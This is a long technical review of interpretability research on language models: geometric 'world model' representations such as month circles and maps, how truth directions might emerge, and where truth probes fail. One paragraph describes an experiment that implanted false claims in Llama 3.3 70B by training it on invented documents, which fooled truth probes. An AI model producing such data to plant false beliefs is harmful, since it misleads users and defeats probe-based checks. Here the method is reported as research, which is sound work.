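Storan and colleagues extended the theory from cycles to other kinds of symmetry. In Bach's chorales, two chords appear near each other about as often if both move up by the same interval, or if both undergo an inversion that turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Averaging over all pairs that these operations connect preserved 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix for the 24 major and minor chords. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords preserved nearly as much.

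This symmetry implies that the major and minor chords should lie on interleaved circles. In the first two coordinates, they follow the circle of fifths from music theory, in which neighbouring chords are a fifth apart. The predicted positions matched those in chord embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and those in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91.

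For stars, the relevant distance is the angle between them in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on that angle, the leading components should place the stars on a sphere, and later ones should be more complicated waves over its surface. Other researchers had already found a sphere in language models' activations for 188 stars and constellations. Storan and colleagues reanalysed these data and found the more complicated waves, in the predicted order, in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the similarity between the activations and the true sky positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names.

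Storan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in text. Four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words gave a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the names were shuffled, while a much larger Wikipedia sample showed almost no relation between co-occurrence and sky position. The guides are weaker evidence than these scores suggest, because the researchers chose them from 24 astronomy books by testing whether their word counts were related to the stars' positions. In simulations, matching the language model's score took 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, and a model of that size could well have been trained on that much.

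The theorems in both studies are about word embeddings. Applying them to language models relies on the observed resemblance between those embeddings and the models' internal representations. The theorems also require a family of words whose co-occurrence has a symmetry, and most words don't belong to one.

### Removing the months from each other's company

The circle may simply reflect how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry for a pair of months in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. This resembles deleting every sentence that mentions two months, except that the other words in those sentences still count. They tested a word-embedding model, not a large language model.

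When each word was represented by 1,000 numbers, the months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between their representations nearly matched the month–month values that the researchers had removed.

The circle survives because the season affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word *i* a time of year *t*ᵢ when it is most common. Its probability at time *t* is

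*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)[1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)],

where *g* is highest at zero and falls as the gap grows. If two words are independent once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)[1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)],

where *K* depends only on the gap between their peak times. The symmetry that the first argument assumed now follows from a latent variable, the time of year. The more seasonal words there are, the larger the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves become, while the months account for only 144 entries in the matrix. In a large vocabulary, erasing those entries therefore makes little difference.

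A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers built a matrix from the twelve months and only ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and the months came out in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no link to a season, the months no longer came out in order.

Maps may depend more than calendars on names appearing together. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional word-statistics models could reproduce maps only when city names appeared together, but a model that works from stored instances did not need this. Whether a circle of months or a map still forms without such co-occurrences presumably depends on how many other words in the text vary with season or place.

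### Which reading this favours

The words that usually appear near the name of a city or month carry a good deal of information about where the city is or when the month falls, and a probe should recover these co-occurrence patterns even on the lookup reading. A successful coordinate probe is therefore much weaker evidence against the lookup and local-rules readings than it first appeared, at least for a coarse map. Word embeddings show that simple statistics can produce a coherent arrangement, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as favouring coherent representations over a large collection of superficial statistics.

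The removal experiment is evidence that the arrangement is more than a record of which months appear together. The embedding lost that record but recovered most of it from a cause that the months share with hundreds of other words. This best fits the broad statistical reading. The map follows from simple statistics, which have that form because of the world. People write about skiing in winter, and about Memphis and Nashville in the same articles.

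The "world" here is whatever the texts describe. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth, which exists only in Tolkien's books and maps. A model trained on text should learn geography as writers describe it, including the places they invent and those they write about too much or too little.

### What a name's spelling gives away

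Some of a probe's score may come from the spelling of names, an even simpler source than co-occurrence. Garg trained predictors only on the sequences of two to four characters in each name and used their scores as baselines for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. Spelling can be quite informative. For example, about a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark moved the state or province to the front so that the probe would not read it from the last token, but it was still in the name.

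| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | below zero and 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% and 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% and 86% |
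| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% and 54% |

For the world and the United States, spelling accounts for more than half of the raw score, but the probes recover most of what remains. For New York City, the smaller model's probe scores below the floor, and the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Borough names and street numbers could explain the New York scores just as well as the detailed city maps that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested large enough models might form.

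Garg set the ceiling at 1 because nobody can calculate how well a place could be located from its name and everything a model might know about it. A lower ceiling would raise the probes' shares.

A baseline built from word embeddings would also capture word associations, such as "Lagos" appearing near "Nigeria". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns published probe analyses with fixed word embeddings in place of language models' activations. It cites a 2021 study that found early language models no better than word2vec at predicting city coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark dismissed that study's relevance because it used small models and a few hundred cities, but they did not test word embeddings on their own data.

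Where language models do better, the 2026 paper distinguishes between sorting places into the right countries and arranging them correctly within each country. Richer word associations should help with the sorting, but a map must also get the arrangement right. Separating the two addresses the same concern as Gurnee and Tegmark's missing-country test and is a fairer comparison than a single score for the whole world.

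### What a co-occurrence map cannot explain

A word embedding gives "May" the same position whether it is a month or a verb, and that position is off the circle formed by the other months. Gemma also places "May" off the circle when the prompt is just the month's name, and the distortion remains through all its layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not explain how the network uses context to distinguish the meanings.

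Pair counts also cannot explain how small transformers came to represent the belief states of the random-random-XOR process, which has no pairwise correlations. Co-occurrence can therefore explain only some of the structure inside these networks.

The theory also explains where a shape comes from but not how a network uses it. To complete "Five months after November is", a model needs a circle of months, but it must also find November on it and work out the position five places further on. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use wave-like representations for addition, but their proofs do not cover such calculations.

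Gurnee and Tegmark offer some direct evidence that a language model uses its representation of time. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. Changing the neuron could change the predicted decade for all three works they show, a song, a film and a book. The neuron clearly affects the model's answers about dates, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether changing it would also change other answers that depend on the date.

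Decoding accurate coordinates from a model is not enough to answer this question. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) decodes the positions of Manhattan street intersections from a trained transformer with an *R*² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 for an untrained one, but does not show that the model uses this layout.

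## Why would a text predictor gain from separating true statements from false ones?

A language model that places November on a circle of months can use the circle to predict words. The benefit of marking whole statements as true or false is less obvious, because the training text contains plenty of both. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give the example of COVID vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy website InfoWars writes that DNA contaminants in them can trigger cancer. When the text comes from InfoWars, a model lowers its loss by predicting the InfoWars claim. Nobody labels either statement as true or false during pretraining, yet researchers have reported truth directions in language models, which are directions in activation space that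 separate true statements from false ones.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs accurate beliefs about how companies will perform. Likewise, an agent in decision theory values only utility, but it chooses by combining utilities with probabilities, and accurate probabilities help it get more utility. A language model could track truth because this helps it predict tokens.

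They don't claim that a language model must do this. They cite evolutionary models in which misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage, and others in which learning about the environment before acting isn't worthwhile. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

The investor analogy is also imperfect. An investor loses money if a company fails, whatever the newspapers reported, but a model gains by predicting even a false report, as with the unnoticed laboratory error in the medical example.

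Some behavioural evidence suggests that models have something like beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from models' outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted their responses to new prompts. It did so well for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability. The test doesn't show how a model stores such a belief.

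A model can also store many facts without marking any statement as true. To complete "The capital of France is", it only needs to have stored "Paris". A separate variable for truth would be useful if the truth of one statement helped to predict the next.

### Inferring what kind of writer produced the text

Joshi and colleagues count text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept. They suppose that training text comes from many sources, or "agents", and that the more truthful agents share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group of agents a persona. No agent is right about everything, but a model that recognises the truthful persona can group a reliable medical writer with a reliable economist. It can then use the earlier part of a passage to predict whether the next claim will be accurate.

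They tested this account on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. They trained linear probes on Alpaca's activations for each question to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses. This is better than guessing but far from reliable. Alpaca had not yet answered, so the probe may have detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

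In a second test, they trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. An automated judge rated 74% of its answers to the remaining questions truthful, up from 39% before. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%. The questions concern unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help with a question about weather and climate. Training on ordinary trivia or web-search questions didn't raise the score. The truthful answers therefore seem to have changed which kind of answer Alpaca gave, without teaching it the facts.

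The change may be partly superficial. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

Researchers used artificial arithmetic problems to get more control over the training data. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, for example, the true answer for 3 and 2 was 5 and the false answer was 1. Every equation began with the name of the agent that produced it. In one dataset, two agents were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In another, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The researchers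 trained a small transformer on each dataset, then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the transformer's answer would be true. When tested on the other half, the probes did better if the dataset contained a truthful group.

The network's predictions showed a similar pattern for one agent that had been truthful about three operators but never used a fourth in training. The network predicted truthful answers from this agent on the fourth operator too, but only if the training data contained a truthful group. Probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the last layer, whichever agent the equation named. Their accuracy was between 79% and 100%, compared with at most 48% for the answers to an unrelated operation. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one based on the agent.

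However, the agent's name is a surface feature, and ordinary text often has similar cues, such as an encyclopaedic style. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features mark the truthful persona in real models, or whether those features are spurious. A probe that appears to detect truth might therefore be detecting style, which a model could track even if it had learned only local rules.

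### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. This truth co-occurrence hypothesis doesn't depend on stylistic cues. A writer who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than usual to claim next that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability.

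Evidence from real text comes from about 71,000 events in articles, each labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false. If the certainly false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certainly false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

These labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset whose annotators had to judge each event only from the text, without using outside knowledge. If a writer reports that an army did not attack a city, the attack is labeled "certainly false", even if the report is accurate. The figures therefore show that statements denying an event cluster together, but they are very weak evidence that false claims do, which is what the hypothesis requires. The hypothesis is still plausible, since some writers and websites are much less reliable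 than others.

### How much a truth variable saves

Ravfogel and colleagues built four-token sequences to see what the hypothesis would imply for training. Each sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability *p*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from *N* possible attributes. The sequences contain no stylistic cues, so a model can tell whether the first attribute is correct only by knowing the fact.

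Suppose a network has memorised all the facts and is predicting the last token. If it ignores whether the first pair was correct, it can do no better than give the correct attribute a probability of about *p* and spread the remaining 1 − *p* evenly over all *N* attributes. When *N* is large, its average loss is close to

−*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*)[log₂ *N* − log₂(1 − *p*)].

A network that uses the first pair to tell which kind of sequence it is in has no loss on the truthful sequences. On the random ones it can only guess, which costs log₂ *N*. Its average loss is therefore

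(1 − *p*) log₂ *N*.

The difference between the two is the saving from a truth variable:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This quantity is called the binary entropy of *p*, and it is in bits because the logarithms have base 2. One bit equals about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used for losses earlier. The saving is 1 bit when half of the sequences are truthful, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are.

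When 99% of sequences are true, most of the reduction in loss comes from the rare false ones. With 512 attributes, the loss on a random last token is 9 bits if the network gives every attribute equal probability, but about 15.6 bits if it gives the correct attribute 99%. Reducing the loss by 6.6 bits on one sequence in a hundred lowers the average by 0.066 bits. The other 0.014 bits come from giving the correct attribute 100% probability instead of 99% on true sequences.

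Whether a sequence is truthful is a hidden state of the source, in the sense used earlier for hidden Markov models. The first pair is almost enough to determine that state, because a random attribute is correct only one time in 512.

### Comparing a statement with memory

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a one-layer transformer that attends equally to every token so far. After training, it processed subjects and attributes in opposite ways. The token "France" adds its stored attribute, Paris, to the activations and subtracts France. The token "Paris" adds its subject, France, and subtracts Paris. If these contributions are equally strong, they cancel after a true pair but not after a false one.

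| First pair | Contribution of the subject | Contribution of the attribute | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | + Paris − France | + France − Paris | nothing |
| Italy, Rome | + Rome − Italy | + Italy − Rome | nothing |
| France, Rome | + Paris − France | + Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |
| Italy, Paris | + Rome − Italy | + France − Paris | Rome − Italy + France − Paris |

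A linear probe can't yet use this difference, because the true pairs and the false pairs have the same average activation. The remainders from the two false pairs are exact opposites, so they average to zero, which is also the average for the two true pairs. The activations also record the current token, but each set of pairs includes Paris once and Rome once, so this record has the same average in both sets. Any weighted sum of the activations therefore has the same average score for both sets, so it can't score both true pairs above some threshold and both false pairs below it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separator exists at this stage, however strong the contributions are.

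The next step, normalisation, divides the activations by their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The activations include a marker for the token's position, which before this step has the same size after every pair. If all the contributions have strength 1, the marker and the record of the current token give the activations a length of √2 after a true pair. After a false pair, the four remaining terms, each halved because attention averages over two tokens, increase the length to √3. Normalisation therefore shrinks the marker to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one, so a linear probe can separate true from false using the marker's size alone.

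The network uses the difference in the activations' length when it predicts the second attribute. The activations are shorter after a true first pair, so normalisation amplifies the stored answer more and the prediction becomes more confident. After a false pair, the network spreads its probability more widely, which lowers the loss.

### Facts first, truth later

The researchers next trained all the parts of a one-layer network, including its attention, on sequences of which 99% were truthful. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the network had learned the facts and predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of truthful sequences. It also predicted the correct attribute, with nearly full confidence, in false sequences. Linear probes could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the network began giving the memorised attribute a lower probability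 in false sequences.

This order makes sense because a network must store a fact before it can compare a statement with it. The remaining improvement was also small and came mostly from one sequence in a hundred. Making false sequences rarer delayed the separation, but the separation still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were truthful.

The separation did not appear when every sequence was truthful, which is consistent with it not improving prediction in that case. However, the simpler network with fixed attention learned to separate true from false even then, as a by-product of learning the facts. When attention could also change, the network learned to attend mainly to the current token and ignore the first pair. The comparison can therefore arise without improving prediction, but a network whose attention can change may stop using the information the comparison needs.

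The pattern was similar in small transformers trained on English sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues paired factual statements that were either both true or both false, such as statements about which languages people speak, and again found that the networks memorised facts first and linearly separated true statements from false ones later. Each network saw only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a single truth variable would cover cities, languages and arithmetic, as the uniformity standard for beliefs requires. But the hypothesis gives a reason for one to develop if writers who are wrong about one subject also tend to be wrong about others.

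### Signs of the same process in larger models

If language models have learned that false statements tend to appear together, false context should make them less likely to give correct answers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B using statements about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones.

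The researchers then subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and added three times the difference to the activations at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so it partly undid the effect of those sentences.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but each also has a simpler explanation. Two wrong answers in a row may make a model predict a third just by continuing the pattern in its prompt. The edit might have made the model more confident in whatever answer it had stored, without changing any estimate of whether the context was true. In the one-layer network, truth and confidence are closely linked, so raising the probability of the correct answer can't distinguish between them.

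The researchers also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model, saved at different points in its training. They gave it four factual statements at a time. The first three, which served as context for the last, were either all true or all false. In the table, the probe score measures how well a probe separated true from false contexts (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The last column shows how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false context, measured by entropy.

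| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The model learned many facts early, and its extra uncertainty after false context kept growing after its memory for facts had nearly levelled off. But there was no sudden second phase, and the probe score was already rising while the model was still learning facts quickly. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it develops gradually over many layers. Their small network therefore shows one way that prediction can produce a truth variable, but in larger models the variable probably arises at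 least partly in other ways.

### True or merely common?

In the four-token data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often, and the network has no other basis for separating true from false. If 99% of the sequences gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would store Sydney and treat Canberra as the error.

Mistakes in real text are not always random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how much this matters by training networks from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability it divided between that solution and the possible errors. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%.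 When the errors in each type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length.

Networks with up to about 3 billion parameters also did not prefer correct solutions to a consistent false rule. With one false rule of a different kind, some probability did shift to the correct solutions, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why. But when the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions four to one, a network preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. He concludes that in these settings the training objective has no inherent "truth compass".

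Random errors had a much weaker effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability, more than its 20% share of the solutions. Independent mistakes usually differ, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when most writers are wrong. This no longer helps when many writers make the same mistake.

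Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately created such mistakes in a large model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. After this training, standard truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. That claim contradicts much more of what people write than the one about concrete does. Whether a model represents a claim as true therefore seems to depend on how well the claim fits with everything else it has learned, as well as on how often the claim appears.

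The persona account allows for another exception. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that people often get wrong, yet Alpaca answered far more of them truthfully after training on other questions. If Joshi and colleagues are right, Alpaca had already learned both the popular mistakes and careful writers' answers, and the training changed which of them it gave. A model could then represent a widespread error as false if some generally reliable writers had contradicted it. If none had, and the error was consistent with the rest of the training text, separating it from the truth would not help the model predict that text.

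## Do truth probes detect truth or features that accompany it?

Researchers train truth probes on statements they have labelled true or false. A successful probe may detect truth or a feature that accompanies truth in those statements, such as how familiar the wording is.

### How researchers find a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected simple statements on six topics, including cities and animals, and trained a small neural network to classify them as true or false from a language model's activations. They repeatedly trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning which words appear in true statements about the test topic. The network's average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

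Collin Burns and colleagues had already devised a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", so that exactly one version was true. A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training lowers

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes giving both versions 0.5. It is 0.25 in that case, but only 0.01 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

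Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built a simple probe from labeled statements. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and scored each new statement by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. They trained the probe on one kind of statement and tested it on others. They also changed the activations of models that were labeling statements as true or false. Adding the direction to the activations for a false statement made the model more likely to call it true, and subtracting the direction from the activations for a true statement had the opposite effect.

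These probes depend on what the model learned in training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On new statements, the probes scored 1.0 with the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 when the model's parameters were set at random. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

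### Negated sentences and irrelevant words

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe on sentences containing "not". The probe had learned from sentences like "Paris is in France" and failed on negated ones, although they concern the same facts. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would fail in this way, because it would also label "Paris is not in France" as true.

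Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised a more general problem for consistency methods in 2023. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it ends with the word "banana", and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe ignores truth and sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the best possible score. Consistency is therefore something that a truth probe should have, but it can't identify one.

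This also happened in practice. When the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the method tended to find the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find her opinion. Labels rule out some features, but not those that match the labels on the training statements as well as truth does.

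### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the failure on negated sentences in 2024. They suggested that a model separates true from false statements along two directions, *t*_G and *t*_P, so that

activations = topic average + τ *t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G separates true from false the same way for both kinds of sentence. The separation along the polarity direction *t*_P reverses when the sentence contains "not".

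The average difference between true and false statements is then 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. A probe that learns the first difference and meets negated sentences will score true ones above false ones by an amount proportional to

(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|².

If the general direction is longer, the probe still works. If the polarity direction is longer, the probe gets negated sentences backwards.

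Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. In layer 7 of a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 they were about equal, and in the middle layers the general direction was stronger. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities behaved as the formula implies. In layers 4 to 10 they were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences but classified negated ones almost exactly backwards, with scores close to 0. In the middle layers they worked on both. The early layers seem to represent whether two names belong together before the network processes the effect of "not" on the sentence.

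Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore depends partly on which layer researchers probe and partly on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, beat chance on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and beat chance on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Beating chance is a weak test, since a score just above 0.5 passes. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so the mixed results for that model are unsurprising.

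Truth probes do not always generalize better in larger models. Garg lists accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for probes trained on statements about cities and tested on the negations of those statements. Accuracy was 0.75 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and only 0.37 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Training on both affirmative and negated sentences largely solves this problem, because the average of *t*_G + *t*_P and *t*_G − *t*_P is *t*_G. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction to statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, together with their negations. It then applied the direction, without refitting, to new statements in each of 15 models, and the scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

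### From number comparisons to translations

A feature such as word choice could still explain a probe's high score. Garg tested classifiers that used only sequences of words and letters. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets they did little better than chance, but on sentences like "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-three" their accuracy was 0.99. Such a sentence is usually true when its first number is high, so the wording alone is nearly enough to classify it. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on these sentences is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth.

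Transfer between topics is a better test. Garg trained a wording classifier on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. It scored 0.49, about chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.97 on the same transfer in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion model. On transfer between statements about cities (with and without "not") and negated translation statements, the wording classifier scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 in the two models.

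Such transfer is the best evidence that the probes detect more than surface features. It also counts against the local-rules reading, which made it unlikely. Word association doesn't explain the first transfer, from number comparisons to translations, either. A probe could use word association to classify translations, since "gato" and "cat" often appear together, but it is hard to see how it would learn to do so from number comparisons.

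Other transfers went badly. A probe trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences had an accuracy of 0.07 in the 13-billion model and 0.55 in the 70-billion model. Chance is 0.5, and the wording floor was 0.00. A probe that detects whether the first number is greater would label both "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-three" and "Ninety-one is smaller than fifty-three" as true. It would be right about every "larger than" sentence and wrong about every "smaller than" sentence, which is almost exactly how the 13-billion model's probe performed.

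The successful and failed probes came from the same models, so the activations contain both a feature that separates true from false statements about numbers and translations and a feature that tracks which number is greater. When the training set includes both "larger" and "smaller", the second feature no longer matches the labels, so the probe must rely on a different one. How well a probe detects truth therefore depends on which alternative features its training data rule out.

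Bao and colleagues tested other kinds of transfer and found that probes trained on single statements also worked on examination and trivia questions, and on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well on "or" for some topics. In a practical test, they had Llama-3.1-8B give 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. Filtering them with a probe kept about 80% of the answers and raised the share that were correct to 64.1%, so more than a third of those kept were still wrong.

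### Unfamiliar wording, counting and invented places

Probes can also fail when the statement stays true but its form changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements from four datasets, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in Star Wars, or translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated some, which reverses the correct label. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score could not be due simply to an old probe failing to transfer. They measured how unexpected each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability.

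In all ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, scores on simple statements started at 0.96 or above and fell steadily. The models' own true-or-false answers got worse faster than the probes did, which suggests that some of the loss came from the models failing to understand the altered text or recall the fact. A typo can also make a city's name impossible to recover. But a French translation or an odd word order leaves the meaning intact, so a robust representation of truth should hold up better under those changes than these models' representations did.

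Truth probes also struggle with statements whose truth the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the information was there but in a different form. A model can check a two-city list by comparing two facts, but it has to keep count for a longer list.

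Results for arithmetic were similar. Probes worked for sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but did much worse with two or three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these harder problems, so in some cases the network may not have contained a correct answer for a probe to find.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They argue that a model cannot have evidence for or against such a claim, so its activations should indicate neither truth nor falsehood. They gave standard probes a way to abstain when uncertain, but the probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. Only the label "false" would be defensible, since the cities are invented.

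Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their own probe on examples of all three categories, and it did better across 16 models. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, as they would be if both lay on a single axis. The third category, "neither", is harder to interpret because its statements contain invented names, and the probe could be detecting unfamiliar strings of letters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that researchers should check whether such statements resemble ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge.

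### Rival explanations

Besides word choice, four properties could explain much of what truth probes find. Each differs from truth on some statements, so researchers can use those statements to test whether a probe detects truth or the other property.

| What a probe might track | Statements that separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood: how probable the model finds the wording | True sentences with unexpected endings, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" |
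| Consensus: what the training text generally supports | Common errors, fiction, and truths that nobody has written down |
| Coherence with context: how well a statement fits the preceding text | True statements after a passage that contradicts them |
| Endorsement: whether the current speaker would assert it | Falsehoods that a character would assert |

Likelihood alone poorly explains how the probes perform on negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the word "France" is more expected than "Australia", so a probe that tracked likelihood should tend to get negated sentences backwards. The probes trained on both kinds of city statement scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations. A network could get these right by combining likelihood with the presence of "not", but that would be close to calculating truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared a direction calculated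 from 50 question-and-answer examples with a baseline that used the probabilities the model gave to the answers. The direction separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.693, well above the baseline. Likelihood still matters, since Haller and colleagues found that unlikely wording makes truth harder to read.

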